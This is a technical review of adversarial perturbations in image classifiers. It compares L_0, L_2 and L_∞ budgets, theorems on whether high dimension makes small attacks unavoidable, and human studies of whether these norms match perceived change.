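| 1 | 4.6 steps | 0.66 steps |
| 3 | 13.8 steps | 2.0 steps |
| 12.2 | 56 steps | 8.0 steps |

The same L_2 budget allows only a seventh as much change per value in the larger image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of a third of a step per value, which a file can't store. An attacker who has to save the image could instead change about 11% of the colour values by one step each.

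Enlarging a 32 by 32 perturbation to 224 by 224 shows how a budget should grow with resolution. If each pixel is copied into a 7 by 7 block, every colour value appears 49 times. The largest value, which sets the L_∞ length, stays the same. The sum of squares grows by a factor of 49, so the L_2 length grows by a factor of 7. The number of changed pixels, which L_0 counts, grows by a factor of 49. For any p above 0, the L_p length grows by a factor of 49^(1/p).

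| Norm | Budget at 32 by 32 | Same change per pixel at 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 | 20 pixels | 980 pixels |
| L_2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| L_∞ | 8/255 | 8/255 |

In their survey *Security Matters*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) give this as a reason why researchers who work with images of different sizes often prefer L_∞. They also consider dividing the L_2 length by the number of coordinates, d, but warn that this may understate the change when d is large. They are right, because the L_2 length of a uniform change grows only as √d. Dividing by d makes a uniform change of 8/255 look seven times smaller in a 224 by 224 image than in a 32 by 32 one. Dividing by √d, as in the table of L_2 budgets, avoids the problem.

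L_∞ is independent of resolution only as a measure of the change to each pixel. The effect on a model can still grow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a linear model, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and every input moves by ε in the worst direction, the output changes by

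ε · m · d.

With weights of the same size, a 224 by 224 image gives an attacker 49 times as much influence as a 32 by 32 image under the same L_∞ budget.

### How each norm came into use

L_2 was the first of these norms to be used. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest L_2 change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. But they reported the size of the changes as root-mean-square values.

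Their results show why that was sensible. For six models of handwritten digits, the average change per pixel needed to make the model misclassify every training image was between 0.058 and 0.14. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average was 0.0065. The equivalent L_2 lengths are between 1.6 and 3.9 for the digits and about 2.5 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. These lengths are similar, but the photographs needed roughly nine to twenty times less change per pixel.

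Szegedy and colleagues also compared their perturbations with random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, chosen to fool the network, made it misclassify every digit. The length of a change is a poor predictor of its effect unless one also knows how the attacker chose its direction.

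Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument for L_∞ on the limited precision of images. A file with 8 bits per colour value discards differences below 1/255. A sensible classifier should therefore give two images the same answer if no colour value differs by more than the sensor or the file can register. This condition applies to each value separately, so the natural measure is the largest change in any one value, which is the L_∞ distance.

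The argument is sound for very small budgets, but it doesn't cover most of those in use. A budget of 8/255 is eight steps wide, and any image viewer can display such differences. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves used 0.25 for handwritten digits, because pixels in these images are essentially either ink or blank paper, and a classifier should be able to cope with large changes in grey level, as people do. That reasoning doesn't extend to photographs, where intermediate values matter.

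Some networks fail even the strict version of the test. Carlini and Wagner report that, in an extreme case, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel made Inception v3, a photo classifier, misclassify images.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, tried instead to change as few pixels as possible. They turned each chosen pixel fully white because they found that smaller steps required changing more pixels. On handwritten digits, 97.1% of their attempts produced the intended wrong label, and the successful ones changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels, or about 4%. The L_2 length of such a change could be as high as √32, or about 5.7, so these changes were small in L_0 but possibly longer in L_2 than those of Szegedy and colleagues.

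Researchers soon used L_0 to evaluate defences. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes how defensive distillation, a training method intended as protection, affected this attack. The attack had to change 14% of the pixels instead of 2%, and its success rate fell to 0.45%.

Carlini and Wagner then tested the same defence under L_0, L_2 and L_∞, and found perturbations that defeated it under all three. They chose these norms because most earlier work had used one of them and the defence was claimed to work under two. They declined to say which norm is best and left finding a better measure of similarity to future work. The three norms have remained standard, although nobody had shown that they were the right ones.

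### How easily each norm can be optimised

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish two ways to search for adversarial perturbations. A researcher can fix a budget and check whether any perturbation within it makes the model err, or can look for the smallest perturbation that does. The second problem is harder, because solving it also solves the first for every budget. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation. Rankings such as *RobustBench* use a fixed budget and report robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

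L_2 and L_∞ are convenient for both questions. If a search exceeds an L_∞ budget, it can reduce every coordinate with magnitude above ε to magnitude ε, and if it exceeds an L_2 budget, it can shrink the whole vector. The set of permitted changes is also convex under either norm, so the average of two permitted changes is also permitted.

An L_0 budget lacks these advantages. The average of two one-pixel changes to different pixels is a fainter change to both, so it breaks a one-pixel limit. The count also jumps from one whole number to the next, and *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023) notes that standard gradient descent, which follows a function's slope downhill, can't work on such a measure. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, because there are about 5 · 10^41 ways to choose 20 pixels from 1,024.

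A model's gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but an L_0 budget lets a pixel change all the way from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 across nine CIFAR-10 models, and −0.21 to 0.04 across five models for larger photographs.

Measurements of L_0 robustness therefore depend heavily on the search method. The table gives the robust accuracy of two models, one trained to resist changes in a few pixels and the other a vision transformer for larger photographs.

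| Search method | Specially trained model, 32 by 32, 20 pixels | Vision transformer, 224 by 224, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by gradients (better of two versions) | 75.0% | 30.5% |
| Random | 35.2% | 40.3% |
| Both of these combined | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| New method from the 2026 study | 34.8% | 26.4% |
| All of these combined | 31.9% | 23.4% |

Anyone who tested the first model only with gradients would conclude that it resists three quarters of attacks, more than twice the true figure. For the second model, the random search is weaker than the gradient search. The last row is still only an upper limit, since a better search might find more failures.

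A budget limits which perturbations are possible, but the search method also influences which ones are found. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) counted the coordinates changed by one method for the L_1 norm and by another for p = 1.01. The counts differed, and the paper attributes this partly to the algorithms and not just to p.

L_p norms have lasted partly because they are convenient. Rony and colleagues describe the fastest attacks as tailored to particular norms. More general attacks, which add a penalty for failing to fool the model, also work with perceptual distances but tend to be slow, they write. Their own algorithm aims to combine the speed of norm-specific attacks with the generality of penalty methods, and they tested it with L_1, L_2 and two perceptual distances.

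### Budgets in recent research

For small colour images, the budgets have hardly changed since *RobustBench* adopted 8/255 in L_∞ and 0.5 in L_2. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), for example, trains models with an L_∞ budget of 8/255 and tests them from 4/255 to 16/255. *RobustBench* also ranks models on common corruptions, which are not chosen by an attacker.

Some researchers use both L_2 and L_∞ to check that their conclusions don't depend on the norm. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of neural networks as models of the brain, notes that an L_2 perturbation can appear to concentrate on the prominent parts of an image. It repeated its L_2 experiments in L_∞, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.97, so the choice of norm made little difference, at least for that purpose.

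Tests in L_0 and L_1 often supplement the main results. *USAD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting perturbed images, uses L_2 and L_∞ in its main experiments and adds tests with L_0 budgets of 10 to 100 pixels and L_1 budgets of 10 to 30. In a 32 by 32 colour image, an L_1 budget of 10 can move ten colour values from 0 to 1, or every value by slightly less than one step of 1/255.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* covers only L_0. For CIFAR-10 it allows 5 or 10 changed pixels on an ordinary model and 20 on models trained to resist perturbations. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels it allows 20, 50 or 100, which is a smaller share of the image. Twenty pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, while 50 are 0.1% of a photograph. Yet with those 50 pixels, the older methods combined reduced a standard network's accuracy to 2.6%.

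Researchers now also apply L_∞ budgets to vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. *TAME* (2026) tests one defence at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. The defence's average accuracy over 11 datasets falls from 53.1% to 45.1% and then 28.8%, so a result at one budget is a poor guide to the result at the next. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses 4/255 and 8/255 for captioning and question answering.

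A budget of 8/255 is routine for CIFAR-10 but counts as severe for large vision-language models. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses it only in additional tests under stronger attacks, where the unprotected version of LLaVA, a widely used open model, fails almost completely. The allowed change per pixel is the same in both fields, but the L_2 length of the total change can reach 12.2 in a 224 by 224 pixel image, seven times the maximum for a CIFAR-10 image.

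*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and reports its main results at 8/255. It also uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance, to compare these perturbations with harmless edits. The perturbations scored 0.067 on average, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image, but far above the 0.006 for saving it again as a high-quality JPEG. The paper calls the perturbations small but doesn't claim they are invisible, because a minority can be seen on close inspection.

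## Does high dimension make small adversarial perturbations unavoidable?

When a model has thousands of inputs, a tiny change to each can change its answer because the effects add up. Researchers have asked whether such failures are flaws in the models or are unavoidable in high dimensions. Several theorems from 2018 support the view that they are unavoidable, but these theorems assume data much more spread out than real images.

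### Why many small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear model like the one in the previous section, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs, the score w·x, with a threshold. An attacker with an L_∞ budget of ε gets the largest increase by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

ε · ‖w‖_1.

If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only about

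ε · ‖w‖_2.

When all the weights have the same size, the first shift is √d times the second, or about 55 times for a 32 by 32 colour image.

Suppose a model adds up the colour values of a 32 by 32 noise image and classifies the image as bright if the total is above average. The totals have a standard deviation of 16. Changing every value by 8/255 with random signs moves the total by about 1.7, which seldom changes the classification. Raising every value by 8/255 moves the total by 96, or six standard deviations, which is enough to get almost any dark image classified as bright.

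Goodfellow and colleagues used this linear argument in 2014 to explain adversarial examples. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that a shift in the score matters only relative to the input's distance from the decision boundary, which may also be large.

The earlier example with two normally distributed classes shows when the objection holds. Let the class means differ by Δ in every coordinate, and let the model weight all coordinates equally. The gap between the classes' average scores is then dΔ, while the attack moves a score by dε. Both are proportional to d, so the attacker needs ε to be about Δ/2 regardless of d.

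High dimension helps the attacker if each coordinate carries less evidence about the class as the number of coordinates grows. The model classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly when √d · Δ/(2σ) = 3.09, where d is the number of coordinates, Δ is the gap between the class means in each coordinate and σ is the standard deviation within a class. Moving a typical input to the decision boundary then takes a change per coordinate of 0.31σ for 100 coordinates, 0.056σ for 3,072 and 0.008σ for 150,528. Such small changes are enough here because the model combines weak evidence from many coordinates.

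### Concentration of measure on a sphere

The linear argument depends on the model, but a geometric argument based on concentration of measure applies to every model that makes some errors. The geometric argument is easiest to follow on a sphere of radius 1.

1. The squared coordinates of a random point on the sphere add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. A single coordinate therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and in high dimension its distribution is close to normal.
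2. Choose any direction as north. A point's height above the equator is one coordinate, so almost all points lie within a few multiples of 1/√d of the equator. For d = 3,072, about 99.7% of them lie within 0.054.
3. Now put all of a model's errors into a cap around the north pole. To contain 1% of the points, the cap has to reach down to a height of 2.33/√d, or 0.042. Its edge is then very close to the equator, where nearly all the other points are.
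4. By the isoperimetric inequality, a cap has the smallest possible neighbourhood of any set with the same probability. If the errors form some other shape, at least as many points lie within a given distance of them.

The table shows how quickly a cap containing 1% of the points comes within reach of the others.

| Dimension | Height at which the cap begins | Angle within which 99% of points reach it |
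|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 157° |
| 100 | 0.23 | 27° |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 4.8° |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.7° |

These distances shrink only relative to the radius. In L_2, noise images of 32 by 32 pixels lie about 16 units from mid-grey, and those of 224 by 224 pixels lie about 112 units away. On spheres with these radii, the cap has the same height, 0.67 units, so only the change per pixel shrinks.

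Distance concentration and concentration of measure are different effects. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere nearly always lie about √2 times the radius apart. This is distance concentration, and it implies that a single misclassified point would be far from almost all others. Concentration of measure instead describes sets of points. A set of misclassified points comes close to most others only when its total probability is large enough.

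### The concentric spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They drew random points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. A network had to tell which sphere each point came from.

After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, which cannot change the correct answer. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average 0.18 away from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search found no errors when there were fewer than 100 dimensions, though some may have existed.

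They also proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√d for any model, where z is 2.33 at 99% accuracy and rises slowly as accuracy improves. For a model that misclassifies one point in ten million, the limit in 500 dimensions is 0.23, so a distance of 0.18 is not surprising. Sixty networks of three designs all came close to the limit. Under this formula, a model must cut its error rate from 1% to less than two in a million to double the distance.

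Another of their networks shows how errors can be rare yet close to typical points. It computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates and compares it with 1. It is perfect if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the weights were outside this range, but the network still made no mistakes on 20 million random points. For a typical point, the effects of the weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards the coordinates whose weights are too high.

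The same network learned a perfect solution when trained on 50 million points, so high dimension alone doesn't make these errors unavoidable. A rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 is always right, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* also constructs a robust classifier for concentric spheres, using the predictable distances between training points.

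### Theorems for any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images with values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube instead of a sphere. They considered a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. In L_2, the share of the class that the classifier gets wrong, or that an attacker can move to another label within a distance ε, is at least

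1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the peak of the class's probability density. The dimension doesn't appear in the formula. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and the theorem guarantees that at least 99.9% of a class lies within one unit of the other label or is already misclassified. Two 32 by 32 noise images are typically 22.6 units apart.

The same formula holds for L_∞, but it gives no useful guarantee because realistic budgets are far below 1. At 8/255, the guaranteed share is negative. A better proof would not help much, because a classifier that only checks whether one colour value is above 0.5 limits an attacker with this budget to changing the label of about 6% of noise images, in any dimension. The brightness model fails on nearly all of them under the same budget.

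In L_0 the one-value classifier is the worst choice, because changing that value always changes the label. Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate bound for L_0,

1 − 2U · exp(−ε²/d),

where ε is now the number of changed coordinates. With the same two classes and 3,072 coordinates, the bound reaches 99% at 136 changed values. For the 60 values in 20 colour pixels, it guarantees nothing.

In these theorems, any change of label counts as a success for the attacker. But in the example above, brightening a dark image may really make it bright, in which case the new label is correct. Proving that inputs lie close to a boundary therefore doesn't show that a model makes mistakes there.

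Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, avoid this problem by requiring that the altered input be misclassified. Their theorem covers any distribution and distance for which measure concentrates. Suppose that, for every set containing at least half of the inputs, more than 99% of all inputs lie within distance b of the set, and that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. If at most half of the inputs were within b of an error, the rest would form a set containing at least half, all more than b from any error. But more than 99% of all inputs would lie within b of that set, including at least one error, which is a contradiction. So more than half of the inputs are within b of an error, and applying the assumption to those inputs shows that more than 99% of all inputs are within 2b of an error.

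For vectors, their examples include the sphere, the cube and the normal distribution in L_2, and any data with independent coordinates in L_0. They quote a bound which implies that, if pixels are independent, a classifier that gets 1% of 32 by 32 images wrong will fail on 99% of them when an attacker can change 97 of the 1,024 pixels. For 224 by 224 images, the attacker needs to change 680 pixels, but the share of pixels changed falls from 9.5% to 1.4%. The argument doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, because it requires some initial errors.

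Shafahi and colleagues suggested that nearby errors might still be too hard to find. However, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that, for data with independent coordinates, an attacker can find them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the dimension, if errors aren't too rare to begin with. Another possible defense is to let the classifier answer "I don't know" for unfamiliar inputs, but Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could then push ordinary images into that category.

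### Noise around one photograph

One version of the argument needs no assumption about how photographs are distributed. A researcher adds independent, normally distributed noise to every colour value of a single photograph, and knows the noise's distribution exactly because they chose it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution, under which a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the smallest neighbourhood among sets of equal probability.

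If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within an L_2 distance of 2.33σ from a misclassified point. For σ = 0.1 and a 32 by 32 colour image, that distance is 0.23, while the noise has an L_2 length of about 5.5. The usual L_2 perturbation budget for such images is 0.5. To keep half of the copies at least that far from any misclassified point, the model must misclassify fewer than three in ten million of them.

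This is strong evidence that fragility in L_2 and errors in noise occur together. But it applies to the noisy copies, and the original photograph could be farther from an error than they are. It also doesn't rule out a model that makes extremely few errors in noise.

### Real images are less spread out

The general theorems give strong guarantees only if a class is not too concentrated, and in high dimension even a small restriction on each coordinate concentrates a class greatly. If a class fills the middle 93% of each coordinate's range evenly, its density is about 10^97 in 3,072 dimensions. The L_2 distance at which Shafahi and colleagues' formula guarantees that 99% of the class is vulnerable then rises from 0.8 to about 6. Shrinking the cube this slightly makes the images hardly any safer, but the theorem no longer shows that they are vulnerable at a distance of 0.8.

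Photographs are far more restricted than that, because neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other. Gilmer and colleagues tested the consequences on the MNIST digits. They looked for a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images and lies as far as possible from the rest, and chose a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. The table compares this half-space with one along a direction of little variation and with the errors of two networks.

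| Set of errors | Share of images | Average L_2 distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space, direction of most variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space, direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Network trained to resist perturbations | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The first row shows that a 1% error rate on these digits doesn't force the average distance below 6.59. The distance in the last row is probably somewhat too large, because attacks can miss the nearest error. Still, training made the network much more robust without reducing its ordinary errors, which would have been impossible for the best networks on the concentric spheres.

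*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that the theorems' conclusion can also fail for classes on a sphere if they are concentrated enough. In one 100-dimensional example, one class fills a small cap and the other spreads over the rest of the sphere. A perturbation of 0.1 can move any point out of the cap, but almost no point of the other class can reach the cap without a perturbation of nearly a quarter turn. When both classes are concentrated in small regions, the example's classifier is robust for both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere bound alone likely does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

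### Measuring concentration in image collections

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for a set of images whose probability is at least a given error rate and whose neighbourhood is as small as possible. The neighbourhood contains every image within the perturbation budget of the set. The probability of the smallest possible neighbourhood is the error under attack that concentration of measure makes unavoidable. Any set they find gives an upper limit on this error, because a better search could only find a smaller neighbourhood.

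For L_∞, they covered the densest groups of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. For L_2, they built the error set from balls. The table compares their results with those of the best published networks of the time.

| Images and budget | Errors in the set found | After expansion | Network's errors | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L_∞ of 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
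| MNIST, L_2 of 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L_∞ of 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The network in the first row is close to the estimated limit. In the other two rows, concentration explains far fewer failures than were observed, and Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that it is "not the sole reason" for them. The networks date from 2018, so later ones may have narrowed the gap.

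The search had also made the limit on robustness look stricter than it is. At an error rate of about 6% on CIFAR-10, searching among boxes gave an error of 18% under attack, or a robustness of 82%. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched among half-spaces instead and raised the robustness estimate to above 93%.

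They also proved that, for independent normal coordinates with equal variance, the error set of a given probability that expands least under an L_∞ budget is a half-space that depends on a single coordinate, like the one-value classifier above. If the coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 8/255 expands an error set containing 1% of inputs to only 1.4%, whatever the dimension. Correlation between coordinates further weakens the guarantee of vulnerability.

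A half-space is a strange set of errors for a real classifier, though, because it might contain the brightest 5% of photographs, including many that are easy to recognise. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) addresses this by adding a condition on how uncertain the labels in the error set are. Neither Mahloujifar and colleagues nor Prescott and colleagues produced a classifier that reaches their limits, and learning one could be much harder than showing that concentration permits it.

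### Does higher resolution make a model more fragile?

Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of resolution from that of content by enlarging MNIST digits, copying each pixel into a block as described earlier. Networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the images grew, but the researchers proved that the best achievable robustness doesn't get worse. If the side of an image doubles, the L_2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier also doubles, so the change per pixel stays the same. Networks trained on perturbed images followed this rule at 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side.

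Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 by 56 digits, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both collections have ten classes, but the photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without special training. The number of coordinates can't explain this difference, which they attributed to the greater complexity of the photographs. They also suspected that their specially trained networks were close to the fundamental limit, but the 2.12% in the table above makes that suspicion doubtful for digits in L_2.

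Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, look for the cause in the networks. They accept that images don't meet the assumptions of the general theorems, and argue that higher resolution should make classification easier. They also correct the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, which predicted that vulnerability grows in proportion to d. Standard methods start training with weights of typical size 1/√d, so the L_1 length of the weights is proportional to √d. A 224 by 224 image therefore gives an L_∞ attacker about seven times as much influence as a 32 by 32 image, rather than the 49 times implied by growth in proportion to d.

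For deep networks, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input plays the role of the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that its L_1 norm also grows as √d at the start of training, for nearly all network designs common at the time. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training but weakened when they penalised large gradients more strongly. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that small adversarial perturbations exist for various convolutional networks with random weights, as networks usually have before training. The proof doesn't cover trained networks.

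The enlarged digits suggest why the growth can persist after training. Suppose a linear model receives every pixel as 49 identical copies. Its answers on such images depend only on the sum of each pixel's 49 weights, so training adjusts all 49 by the same amount and preserves their random initial differences. An attacker can exploit those differences by changing each copy separately, in the direction of its own weight. Penalising large weights removes these differences, because equal weights give the same answers with a smaller penalty.

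In this example, the number of directions in which the data vary, called the intrinsic dimension, is far smaller than the number of coordinates. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) links adversarial vulnerability to this gap.

*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval* (2020) refines a result by Amsaleg and colleagues on how far someone must move an item to change its rank in a search. Relative to the distances between items, the required distance shrinks as the intrinsic dimension near the query rises. Suppose the number of items within distance r of the query grows as r^m, where m is the intrinsic dimension, not the number of coordinates. The nearest of 100 items is then about 100^(−1/m) times as far from the query as the hundredth. Moving the hundredth item into first place means shortening its distance from the query by 37% for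 m = 10, by 9% for m = 50 and by only 0.15% for m = 3,072.

The handwritten digits discussed earlier have an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 10, so a change of 37% is not small. Intrinsic dimension does not explain tiny perturbations well for such data, although it may contribute to them for more varied photographs.

### How much dimension explains

On CIFAR-10 with an L_∞ budget of 8/255, the ordinary network that Yang and colleagues tested misclassified about 6% of the images without an attack and all of them under attack. Prescott and colleagues estimate that concentration of measure makes an error rate of less than 7% unavoidable at this budget. The comparison is rough, but it implies that nearly all of the additional failures have another cause. The result is similar for L_2 with a budget of 0.49, close to the usual 0.5, where Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set of errors that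 grew only from 5.1% to 5.8%.

The number of coordinates still affects how much damage poorly chosen weights can do. Better training can reduce it, at least in the experiments with enlarged digits and penalised gradients. But nobody has shown that a learnable classifier can come close to the limits estimated for CIFAR-10, so some of the remaining fragility may be unavoidable for reasons other than dimension.

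## Do L_p norms match what people see as a small change?

In the theorems and experiments so far, a perturbation counts as small when its L_p norm is small. People looking at the picture often judge the change differently. They notice where it falls and what it depicts, neither of which an L_p norm measures.

### Equal lengths, different pictures

An L_p norm adds up the sizes of the changes without regard to their positions or signs. You can therefore move the changes to other pixels, or turn increases into decreases, and the perturbation keeps its length. (An earlier example shuffled two whole images in the same way. Here the picture stays as it is and only the change to it moves.)

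*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Scattering the same 20 changes over the image, with signs reversed where a pixel would otherwise leave the valid brightness range, produces a 3 with some specks on it. Both sets of changes have the same size in every L_p norm.

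The signs of the changes matter just as much. Raising every colour value of a photograph by 8/255 makes it slightly brighter. Raising some values and lowering others by that amount at random adds a faint grain, and carefully chosen signs can draw the faint outline of another object. No L_p norm can distinguish perturbations that differ only in the signs or positions of their entries, because they have the same length for every p. Another norm could distinguish the two changes of equal L_2 length described earlier, because their L_0 and L_∞ lengths were very different.

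This is true in any dimension, but higher dimensions allow many more arrangements. A 2 by 2 grey image has six ways to choose two pixels to change. A 28 by 28 image of a digit has about 2.5 · 10^39 ways to choose 20, and very few of them turn it into another digit.

Distance concentration plays no part in this. The stroke and the specks would have equal lengths even if the distances between images varied enormously.

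### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a small L_p distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, meaning that images can look alike when they are far apart in L_p distance and look different when they are close.

Two images can look alike without being close in L_p distance, as slight rotations and shifts show. Sharif and colleagues measured two such changes to 32 by 32 photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse. Each picture still looks much the same, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values differ, the L_2 distance is at least 15.8 and the L_∞ distance is at least 0.87. For comparison, two unrelated noise images of this size are about 22.6 apart in L_2.

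To show that images separated by a small L_p distance can still look different to people, researchers recruited 399 people in the United States. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw the original images, a second saw images altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. If the groups disagree about what an image shows, its versions can't look alike.

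A team member made the third group's digits by hand. For the photographs, the researchers used SSIM, a measure that compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. In the L_2 test, they started the attack from an image with high SSIM to the original for the second group and from one with low SSIM for the third. Both starting images were at the same L_2 distance from the original. In the L_∞ test, they raised the SSIM after each step for the second group and lowered it for the third.

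| Images | Size of the change | Correct labels, originals | Correct labels, altered to fool a network | Correct labels, altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | L_0 of about 5% of the pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Small photographs | L_2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Small photographs | L_∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The results for digits are the most convincing. The hand-made versions changed 4.5% of the pixels on average, close to the 4% changed by Papernot and colleagues' attack, and people were confident in their wrong answers. The budgets for photographs were large. An L_2 length of 6 is twelve times the usual budget of 0.5, and an L_∞ length of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might not mislead people.

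Even so, any L_2 budget large enough to allow harmless changes, such as the rotated horse and the shifted dog, also allows harmful ones. Those two images are at least 15.8 from their originals, while other changes of length 6 already cause many people to misread a photograph.

### When people first notice a change

People can give two images the same label and still see that they differ. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured the just-noticeable difference, the point at which a change first becomes visible. They enrolled 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

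The participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. They pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step, stopped when they first noticed it, and could look back at the original. Sen and colleagues used ten kinds of change for each photograph. Eight altered colour values by equal amounts, with the number of values altered ranging from one to all 268,203. The other two were adversarial perturbations aimed at a neural network.

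One comparison tests every p at once. If s colour values each change by a, the L_p length is

a · s^(1/p).

Two changes with the same s therefore have the same length only if they also have the same a. If perception followed any L_p norm, people would notice both at the same a, wherever the changes were in the image. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps of 1/255 and the change around the eyes at 37. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments.

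How visible a change is also depends on which colour channels it affects. In the panda photograph, the median participant noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 57.5 steps. When the 288 values came from all three channels of 96 pixels, the median participant noticed the change at 31 steps.

The next table gives one comparison for each of three norms. If the norm matched perception, its two lengths would be about the same.

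| Norm | Photograph | Change with the shorter length when noticed | Change with the longer length when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | Panda | 96 scattered pixels: 35 | An adversarial perturbation: 4,190 |
| L_2 | Macaw | An adversarial perturbation: 4.1 | Every colour value: 17.3 |
| L_∞ | Cat | A square of 101 by 101 pixels: 0.047 | A rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 0.137 |

L_0 fails too, because whether people noticed a change to a given set of pixels depended on its strength.

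In one case, a change to fewer pixels was easier to see than an equally strong change to more pixels. The median participant noticed a change to a central square of the panda photograph at 6 steps, but a change to the whole photograph only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made the change easier to notice. The common L_∞ budget of 8/255, or 8 steps, therefore allows a change that at least half of the participants noticed.

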